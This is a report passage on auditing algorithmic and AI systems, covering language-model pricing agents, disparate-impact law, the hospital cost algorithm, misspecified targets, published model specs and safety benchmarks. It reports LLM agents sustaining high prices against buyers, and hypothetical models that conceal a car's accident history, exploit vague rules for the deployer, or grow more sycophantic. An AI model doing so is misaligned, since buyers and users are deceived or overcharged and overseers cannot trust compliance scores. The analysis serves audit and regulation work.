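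Most standard learning algorithms ended up close to the competitive price in this market, though some took millions of rounds. They included algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret, which in theory must do so. The outcome with language models depended on how the researchers deployed them. Two agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Two agents that saw only a summary and chose a probability for each price every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

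Bichler and colleagues suggest that a language model may pass up a profitable price cut because it predicts that the cut would lower its rival's future prices. Such foresight leads to high calibrated regret. Two agents that share the market at a high price could each almost double their immediate profit by charging slightly less, so both should fail the audit. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine how a company deploys a model, as well as the model and its prompt. An audit of sales records has an advantage here because the records reflect all of those choices.

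Small changes in a prompt can also change prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who had found that pairs of GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price. It used two versions of the prompt, both of which made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One also warned the agent not to undermine profitability, while the other encouraged it to experiment and stated that lower prices usually increase sales volume.

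Garra used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect in the same direction. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. Garra then tested ways to lower prices, measured on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Under the first prompt, the average was 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 when the prompt warned that somebody was monitoring the market, and 0.08 when the agents lost profit in proportion to their past overcharging. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed the average below the competitive level for that larger market. With only seven runs in each condition, these figures are rough.

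Buyers did better under the second prompt, which told the agents that cutting prices might be a good way to make money but didn't tell them to consider buyers' interests.

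## Whether a fairer system would cost the deployer anything

The regret audit penalizes a seller for giving up profit, even when its customers benefit. A deployer that pursues its own objective well enough also passes a test in American discrimination law that sounds better for the people affected. The test is whether the deployer could have treated a disadvantaged group better without giving up any of its own objective. Such a deployer passes because it has no improvements of that kind left to make.

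### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

A practice has a *disparate impact* if it burdens one protected group, such as a race or a sex, more than another, whatever the deployer intended. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs without showing that either was related to job performance. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of American civil rights law that covers employment (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

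The official summary of the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, decided in 2009, describes three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs.

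Lawyers call the alternative in the third step a *less discriminatory alternative*. The term doesn't specify how well the alternative must serve the employer. The law firm Nixon Peabody's note *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes a loose version of the requirement for housing cases, in which the alternative need only achieve "the same or similar goals". In a strict version, the alternative must serve the deployer at least as well as the existing practice.

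### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, an executive order quoted by Financial Services Perspectives made it national policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) then removed it from its Title VI rules, which cover organizations that receive federal money. The Departments of Commerce (2026), Transportation (2026), Education (2026), and Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) did the same. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21.

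In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on how the federal employment regulator applies the doctrine. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the opinion found the regulator's guidelines unconstitutional and proposed a change to each of the three steps. A challenger would have to show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. The employer would only have to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The challenger's alternative would then have to be equally effective, which is the strict version of the test. Legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works, according to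 the abstract of their essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

Disparate-impact doctrine still exists outside federal enforcement. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. In August, the housing department, HUD (2026), was still consulting on a proposal to remove its disparate-impact regulations. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment, according to the fair-housing group NFHA (2026).

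### Why an exact optimizer has no free alternative

Let V(a) measure how well a practice a serves the deployer's need, and suppose one practice, a*, has a higher V than any other. Under the strict test, a challenger has to find an alternative with V(a) at least as high as V(a*), and there isn't one. The deployer therefore wins at the third step, however large the disparity and however little the deployer would give up to reduce it.

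The invented bank from earlier refuses applicants with a 79% chance of repaying because it would lose an average of £5 on each loan. Those applicants would gain an average of £37 each. Even if nearly all of them belonged to one ethnic group, the bank would still pass the strict test, because lending to them would cost it money.

This assumes that the court accepts the deployer's whole objective as its business need. If a warehouse only needs workers who can lift 25 kilograms, many selection methods will serve that need equally well, and some will exclude fewer women than others. But if the court accepts that the warehouse needs the most productive workforce it can get, there may be only one best method.

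In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst made a related argument about the second step. Under case law and the federal employment guidelines, an employer can justify a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to find predictive patterns, so a more accurate model gives the employer a stronger defence. Unless a challenger can show that the patterns are spurious, Title VII appears to permit their use, even if they reflect past prejudice or flawed data.

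*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) describes the third step geometrically. Each possible algorithm has an average error for each of two groups. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other algorithm does at least as well on both groups' errors and on the gap between them, and better on at least one of the three. Under this description, a challenger must show that the deployer's algorithm is off the frontier.

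The algorithm with the lowest total error is on the frontier if no other algorithm has the same total. The fairest point, where the gap between the groups is smallest, is also on the frontier. A company that cares only about accuracy and one that sacrifices as much accuracy as necessary to close the gap can therefore both pass. Liu and Molinari also show how to estimate an algorithm's distance from the fairest point. An auditor would learn more about the deployer's priorities from that estimate than from a pass.

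### Testing for a free improvement

In practice, an auditor has to search for a better algorithm using limited data, and might find one that looks better only by luck. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that guards against this. In the paper, "accuracy" means any objective other than fairness, including profit. The null hypothesis is that no permissible algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and also reduce the disparity between them. The auditor decides what is permissible, for example by limiting how many people the algorithm may select.

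The test has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to build a candidate algorithm by any reasonable method.
3. Use the other part to test whether the candidate is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and fairer. The largest of the three p-values is the result for this round, so the candidate has to succeed on all three.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below 2.5%.

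Repeating the split protects the deployer from an auditor who wants to find a violation. If each split had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who secretly tried ten splits would get at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Auerbach and colleagues prove that taking the median over enough splits makes this manipulation less likely to succeed.

An exact optimizer will nearly always pass. Suppose the objective is average profit per applicant. An algorithm that earned more from both groups would earn more overall, so none exists if the deployer's algorithm is already optimal. With enough data, the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. By Bayes' rule, a pass can then multiply the odds that the deployer gives weight to others by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

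A pass also doesn't show that the deployer is at its optimum, because the auditor may have missed a better algorithm by searching badly or having too little data. A failure is more informative, because a real improvement shows that the deployer is not at its optimum, even if a crude search found it.

### A hospital's care programme

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied in 2019. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. A large hospital used it to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme, automatically enrolling the 3% with the highest risk scores. The data covered 43,202 white patients and 5,582 Black patients.

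The researchers measured accuracy by the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year. The disparity was the difference between the averages for Black and white patients. Their candidate algorithms predicted illnesses instead of costs and enrolled about the same share of patients. The table averages the results over seven random splits.

| | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
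|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Disparity | 1.41 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, the Black patients who got into the programme were considerably sicker than the white patients who did. The candidate algorithms selected sicker patients in both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001. The researchers then raised the required improvement to see how large an improvement the data would support, and found that the hospital could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy.

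But when they measured accuracy by the enrolled patients' health costs, which the algorithm had been built to predict, they could not show that an alternative would reduce the disparity without losing accuracy.

The hospital fails the test if it needs to find sick patients, but passes if it needs to find expensive ones. Someone has to decide at the second step which of these needs is legitimate, and they can't decide that from the statistics. Barocas and Selbst had listed the choice of what to predict as one way data mining can disadvantage a group.

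Auerbach and colleagues expected that HHS would be the agency to bring a case like this under Title VI, but HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules in July 2026. Private plaintiffs cannot bring such a case instead, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision limits their Title VI claims to intentional discrimination.

### Where the test still has power

The strict test can detect a deployer that could have done better by its own standards. It can also be informative when several systems serve the deployer equally well.

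Suppose a bank can choose among ten models that would earn the same profit but refuse different people. If a bank that gives no weight to its applicants picks at random, it will choose the fairest model a tenth of the time. A bank that gives even a little weight to fairness will always choose it. So if an auditor can compare all ten models and passes the bank for choosing the fairest, the odds that the bank cares about fairness rise tenfold. A pass would be much weaker evidence if only one model maximized profit. Even with ten to choose from, though, the bank might have picked the fairest to avoid a lawsuit.

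Two models rarely earn exactly the same profit, but banks often have to choose between models whose profits are too close to tell apart with the data they have. Auerbach and colleagues cite several methods for searching among such models, including one that finds the lowest disparity among all models that meet a chosen standard of business performance.

Better data and more computing power make these ties less common. A bank that can measure profit precisely may find that one of the ten models earns 0.01% more than the others. If that model is also the least fair, the bank can now choose it and still pass the strict test.

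### What a small tolerance can achieve

A regulator could instead require the deployer to accept an alternative that is slightly worse for it. Auerbach and colleagues' test allows for this, because the auditor can set the required change in accuracy to a negative number, such as −1%.

A small tolerance can go a long way. Suppose the deployer can vary its behaviour continuously, and its profit is a smooth curve with a maximum. At the maximum the curve is flat, so moving a small distance δ away from it reduces profit only by about

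½ × c × δ²

where c measures how sharply the profit curve bends. The people affected are usually not at the best point for them, so their benefit still has a slope, s. Moving in the direction that helps them raises their benefit by about s × δ. For small changes, δ² is much smaller than δ.

For example, the monopolist with a unit cost of 0.1 and a most profitable price of 0.55 loses exactly δ² in profit if it changes its price by δ. A price cut of δ gives buyers 0.45δ + δ²/2.

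| Price | Profit given up | Buyers' gain | Buyers' gain per unit of profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 46 |
| 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0238 | 9.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.2025 | 0.3038 | 1.5 |

Cutting the price from 0.55 to 0.50 costs the seller 0.0025, about 1.2% of its profit, and raises buyers' surplus by 0.024, or 23%. Even if the seller accepted a loss of only 0.01% of its profit, it could raise buyers' surplus by 2%.

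The same thing happens at the bank. Suppose it has 100 applicants at each percentage point of repayment probability. Lowering the cut-off from 80% to 79% costs the bank £250 in expected profit and gives the extra borrowers £3,850. Lowering it from 80% to 78% costs £1,000 and gives them £7,400. Doubling the reduction roughly doubles the benefit to borrowers but quadruples the cost to the bank.

The argument fails if the deployer can't make small changes. If the bank's applicants all had either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying, nobody would be just below the cut-off. The next loan would cost the bank £200 on average and leave the borrower £80 worse off. The argument also fails where both sides want the same thing, as when a bank and its borrowers both benefit from more accurate forecasts.

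Adding a tolerance to the test can help show how much weight a deployer gives to others. Suppose the auditor fails a monopolist if giving up another 0.0025 of profit could raise buyers' surplus by more than 0.02. A seller charging 0.55 fails, because buyers could gain 0.024. A seller that valued £1 of benefit to buyers at 20p would already charge 0.50 and would pass, because giving up another 0.0025 of profit would raise buyers' surplus by only about 0.011.

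If the seller knows about the rule in advance and faces a large enough fine, it will cut its price just enough to pass, even if it cares only about profit. A pass then shows that the seller obeys the law. Buyers still get the lower price, which may be all the regulator wants.

The rule would also go beyond disparate-impact law, which compares groups. A monopolist that charged everyone 0.55 might burden no protected group more than another, and a challenge would then fail at the first step.

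### Who should set the tolerance

The obvious objection to a tolerance is that it transfers value by regulation. The strict test never requires a deployer to adopt an alternative that serves it less well, but a tolerance makes it give something up for other people's benefit, much like a tax. When the monopolist cuts its price to 0.50, its existing customers pay 0.0225 less in total. The monopolist makes most of this back by selling to new customers, but it is still worse off.

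HUD objects to disparate-impact liability even without an explicit tolerance. It argues that the doctrine burdens organizations with litigation and compliance costs, and cites the executive order's claim that employers have found it harder to hire on merit. It also argues that the threat of liability pushes organizations to consider race in ways the Constitution forbids. A tolerance could make these problems worse if it led to more lawsuits. The constitutional concern applies most directly to rules about racial disparities, and much less to a rule requiring a monopolist to lower its price for everyone.

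A tolerance of zero also affects who gets what, because it allows the bank to refuse a loan worth £37 to the applicant in order to avoid an expected loss of £5. There are good reasons to let companies make many such choices, since banks are businesses and someone has to bear the cost of loans that lose money. But choosing zero needs a justification just as much as choosing 1% does.

Courts already allow some leeway when they judge the size of a disparity. Auerbach and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which six federal appeals courts endorsed asking whether a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, while three opposed it. This leeway benefits the deployer by excusing small harms. Similar leeway on cost would benefit the people affected, because a fairer system would not be ruled out for costing the deployer slightly more.

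If deployers set the tolerance themselves, those that care only about profit will choose zero. If nobody sets it explicitly, it will depend on the auditor's data, because an audit that cannot detect a 2% loss of profit will count an alternative with that loss as free. Courts could decide case by case, but companies would then learn what they owed only after a lawsuit. Since the decision is about how much some people should give up for others, it is probably best for a legislature, or a regulator it has explicitly authorized, to announce the figure in advance.

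The rule would also have to state what the tolerance is a percentage of and what baseline to measure losses from. For a shop with a 2% profit margin, 1% of revenue is half its profit. If each audit measured the loss from the deployer's current behaviour instead of its most profitable behaviour, a regulator could demand another 1% every year. Each new demand would achieve less. Cutting the monopolist's price from 0.50 to 0.45 costs three times as much profit as the first cut of the same size, and benefits buyers only slightly more.

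## Checking a system against its stated target or written rules

The hospital's algorithm could pass or fail the search for a fairer alternative, depending on what the hospital needed it to predict. Many audits, however, take the target as given and check only whether the system meets it.

A *specification* is a written or formal statement of what a system should do. It can be a single quantity to predict or a rulebook of many pages. Engineers use *verification* to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether the specification requires the right thing.

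Suppose the invented bank's written lending rule is to approve all applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying and no others. An auditor runs 10,000 test applications through the software, and it follows the rule every time. The bank with λ = 1 has a written cut-off of 75%, and its software also follows its rule every time. Both banks pass verification because the auditor checks each bank's software against that bank's own rule, even though the first bank refuses some applicants whom the second accepts.

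A more capable system meets its specification more reliably, but the specification stays the same. To validate the specification, somebody has to compare it with an outside standard, such as what borrowers need.

### A score that predicted cost and understated illness

The hospital algorithm shows how much the two checks can differ. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital's care programme provided dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores and referred the rest of the top 45% to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

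The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, and they could link these to the patients' medical records. The inputs did not include race.

The first check compared the scores with cost, which the algorithm's maker had trained it to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so the algorithm passed verification.

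They then compared the scores with how ill patients were. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance, and because many Black patients trust the health system less. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. An algorithm that forecasts costs accurately will reproduce these differences, because it correctly predicts that some sick people will receive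 less care.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

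| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm trained on total cost was the best at finding expensive patients, and the one trained on illness was the best at finding sick ones. But the share of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with the illness algorithm as with the cost algorithm. The new cost algorithm, which the researchers had tailored to this hospital, selected a smaller share of Black patients than the commercial one, although the two figures come from slightly different samples.

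The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health, 29.2%.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, the maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

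The maker had its own reason to cooperate, because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and cost was a poor target for that. A hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would do worse if it switched away from cost, since its top group would account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. Validation would reveal the same gap in illness, but the hospital would have no reason of its own to fix it.

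### When the target leaves something out

Cost is at least related to illness, but a target can also entirely omit something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what a strong optimizer does to whatever the target omits.

In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a machine a target that includes only some of them. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles at an optimum, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target.

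This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it is a disaster. Suppose that, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Then for every u, target and omitted attribute, optimization will eventually bring the person's overall value down to u or lower, if the attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so there is no such guarantee without this condition.

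An invented example with two attributes shows how this works. A recommendation system affects revenue r and users' wellbeing w, on scales that can go below zero. The two can add up to at most 4, and the overall value is

10 − 2^(−r) − 2^(−w)

Each further fall in either attribute therefore does twice as much damage as the one before. The target mentions only revenue.

| Revenue (in the target) | Wellbeing (omitted) | Overall value |
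|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.00 |

An auditor who checks the system against its target sees an improvement in every row, but overall value improves only at first. How bad the final outcome is depends on how far wellbeing can fall. If wellbeing could not go below 1, the system would stop at an overall value of 9.38, higher than at the start.

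Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the community's wellbeing. The designers put the first two in the target because they are easier to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls, as it does with any other pair.

Experiments have found something similar. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a finding by Pan that more capable agents often achieved "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. Those agents were far weaker than current systems, but the finding suggests that greater capability can make a flawed target more harmful.

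One remedy is to keep revising the target. In the two-attribute example, the owner would begin with revenue, which is initially worth much more at the margin than wellbeing, and stop when both reach 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the machine does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. Another remedy is to forbid the machine from affecting anything outside the target, which is hard when nobody has a complete list of what to protect.

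In the model, the same person values everything and wants to correct the omission. But if a company gets the revenue and the wellbeing is its users', a company that cares only about revenue has made no mistake by leaving wellbeing out, and it would be satisfied with the last row of the table. Users may protect themselves by leaving, so that falling wellbeing eventually reduces revenue too, but only if they can tell what is happening and have somewhere else to go.

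### Targets that are almost right

Listing everything people value would not fully solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant whose AI system buys ingredients and prepares meals. The system's target includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, and the system has accurate data on both. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

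They prove a general version of this for worlds with limited possibilities. If people would hate even one state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, then some target leads a strong optimizer to that state, even though the target rewards every attribute people care about.

A second example involves a railway junction with two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting only one, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which makes them crash. A system might share the first three values but assign 1 to the crash. A strong optimizer with these values will crash the trains.

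With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and one disagreement is still enough. An auditor who compared the system's values with people's on 10,000 random settings would have about a 1% chance of finding the disagreement, but the optimizer would choose that setting. Agreement on randomly chosen cases is therefore weak evidence about a strong optimizer. The auditor would do better to examine the states the system would choose.

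Cross and colleagues show that such targets exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They acknowledge that one of their constructions is unnatural because it adds a thin spike of high value at the worst possible state. They suggest considering systems that optimize less hard. One such design, a quantilizer, chooses from the best actions, say the top 10%, instead of always taking the best one.

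A system can also audit every action correctly and still make people worse off, if the audit weighs harms differently than they do. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) models an AI system that scores the harm of each possible action and never takes one that scores worse than doing nothing. Suppose the score gives deceit a weight of 4 and aggression a weight of 1, while the community cares about them equally. An action that removes one unit of deceit and adds three units of aggression improves the score by 1 but leaves the community worse off by 2. If the audit gives no weight to the harms the community cares about, its guarantee doesn't protect the community from them.

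### The rules that AI companies publish

For a language model, the specification may be a long document in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training Claude.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own rules. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and staff from across the company approve them. OpenAI also takes feedback from the public. Anthropic lists two lead authors and many other contributors, including several Claude models, and thanks external reviewers.

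The companies are open about having their own interests. One of OpenAI's three stated goals for the Model Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". The others are to empower developers and users, and to prevent serious harm to users or others. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that these goals can conflict. Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success.

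They also make promises to other people. OpenAI promises to "optimize model responses for user benefit and not revenue". Its strictest rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override, protect outsiders as well as users. For instance, they forbid models to help with bomb-making.

Anthropic calls businesses that build products on Claude *operators*. In this report's terms, they are deployers, and their customers are among the affected parties. Operators can restrict what Claude discusses, but "there are things users are entitled to that operators cannot override". Askell and colleagues also distinguish the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should only take into account. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

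### What the compliance tests measure

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that there is some evidence on whether models follow these documents, both from models' behaviour and from developers' procedures, but with significant gaps in each. One of its examples is the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's published report on the model, which it released in 2025. The card includes a test of whether GPT-5 respects the instruction hierarchy, which ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses, then those of users. A deployer that cares only about itself would want the model to pass this test, at least where the deployer's instructions conflict with a user's.

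In March 2026, OpenAI released a broader set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The tests cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. The instructions for the tests include a sample run of 587 test cases, in which GPT-5 grades an older OpenAI model's answers. OpenAI reports that its models follow the document more closely over time. It believes that most of the improvement is real, with a small part arising because the tests apply newer rules to older models.

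OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still don't fully follow its written rules. Training may lag behind changes to the rules, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or miss unusual situations. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

Better training and testing could reduce these verification problems, but better tests would not make up for what the documents leave open. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles often fail to settle particular cases because they conflict or are too vague. Razeghi cites research by Buyl and colleagues on the comparisons that developers use to train models, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers. In a large share of these comparisons, the stated principles either conflicted or favoured neither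 answer, so whoever chose had to use discretion.

When rules leave a system discretion, it can use that discretion to serve only its deployer. Suppose a shop's chatbot must be both helpful and brief, and a customer asks which of two laptops to buy. It would be helpful to mention that the cheaper one is good enough, but the chatbot can leave that out to be brief. It can resolve every such conflict in the shop's favour without clearly breaking a rule.

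Razeghi also points out that in many tests, a model judges answers somebody else wrote. In real use, the model writes its own answers, and these may be of kinds the test never includes. If 30% of its real answers are of such kinds, its failure rate in use could be up to 30 percentage points higher than its failure rate on the test.

### Which rules can reveal concern for others

A compliance test can provide evidence about a system's concern for others only where the rules require something against the deployer's interests. Most businesses want a chatbot that writes clearly, gets its facts right and follows instructions. They also want it to refuse to help build bombs, because a scandal or a lawsuit would cost far more than losing the customer. That rule may save lives, but a model that cares only about its deployer would follow it too.

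Some rules instead treat visible concern for other people as a failure. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and it violates the rules if it first asks the user to address the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI gives this example because it does not want to decide moral questions for its users. That is reasonable, and a lecture would probably do little for smokers, but a model that raises their interests still scores lower on the test.

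Honesty in a negotiation is different because it can lose the seller money. Suppose a model is selling a used car that has been in an accident, and the buyer asks about the car's history. Admitting the accident will lower the price by £1,000. A model that serves only the seller will conceal it unless it expects the buyer to find out and sue, whereas one that follows Anthropic's document will tell the truth. OpenAI's commitment to put users' benefit ahead of revenue could also lose it money, for example when the best advice is to stop using the product for the day.

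An overall compliance score can hide these cases. Suppose a test has 90 questions about rules that deployers would want anyway and 10 about rules that work against their interests. The table compares two invented models.

| | Cost-free rules (90 questions) | Costly rules (10 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves only the deployer, very capable | 88 correct | 1 correct | 89% |
| Follows the costly rules, less capable | 80 correct | 9 correct | 89% |

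The two models' totals are identical. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer to a costly question makes the odds that an auditor is looking at the second model nine times higher. A correct answer to any other question slightly lowers those odds, because the first model gets more of the other questions right. An auditor interested in users or outsiders should therefore ask for separate results on the costly questions and check who bears the cost. Operators bear the cost of the protections that Anthropic gives their users, whereas OpenAI itself bears the cost of putting users' benefit ahead of its own revenue.

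A model can pass the costly questions simply because its developer trained it to follow the document. The test is still useful, since the car buyer gets an honest answer. But a model that is only following a rule about honesty may ignore the buyer's interests where the document has no rule, for instance by rushing the buyer into a decision.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by relying less on rules. It wants Claude to have "genuine care" for people and to use judgement in unforeseen situations. This makes the document more demanding but also makes compliance harder to check, because a list of required answers can't show whether a model cares. An auditor would have to test what the model does when caring for people conflicts with other goals, for example when a company's interests differ from those of its users.

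## Safety scores of language models that rise with capability

Most safety tests of language models are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score many models in the same way, whatever a particular company's written rules say. If a score for truthfulness or fairness rises whenever a developer builds a more capable model, a company that only wants a better product will get a better safety score too, even if it isn't trying to protect users or bystanders.

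### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Score 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the results on a common scale.
2. Combine the 12 results into one capability score for each model. The weights come from the *first principal component*, which is the weighted combination on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.
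3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

The table gives some of the results. A higher score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

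| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
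| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between two ordinary capability tests averaged 67.5%, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

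MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena count as tests of alignment because they measure whether a model gives people the answers they want. People want competent answers, and a company trying to attract customers wants its model to provide them. ETHICS mainly tests moral knowledge, which is useful even to a deployer that cares about nobody else. For example, it helps a chatbot avoid offending people. The more capable models had more of this knowledge, but they were also more sycophantic.

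These findings are about 2024 models, such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Only the weapons result is true almost by definition, since the benchmark tests knowledge of dangerous biology and gives a lower safety score for more correct answers.

### Two ways to score calibration

The 2024 study also covered calibration, which concerns a language model's confidence in its own answers. Calibration appeared to improve with capability under some measures but not others.

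One measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another, the *RMS calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share that is correct. It squares these gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Lower is better on both measures. If q is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence, then

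Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of q(1 − q)

The second term is unrelated to calibration. It shrinks as q approaches 1, so a model that gets nearly everything right has a good Brier score unless its confidence is badly wrong. Each of the three invented models below has the same confidence in all its answers.

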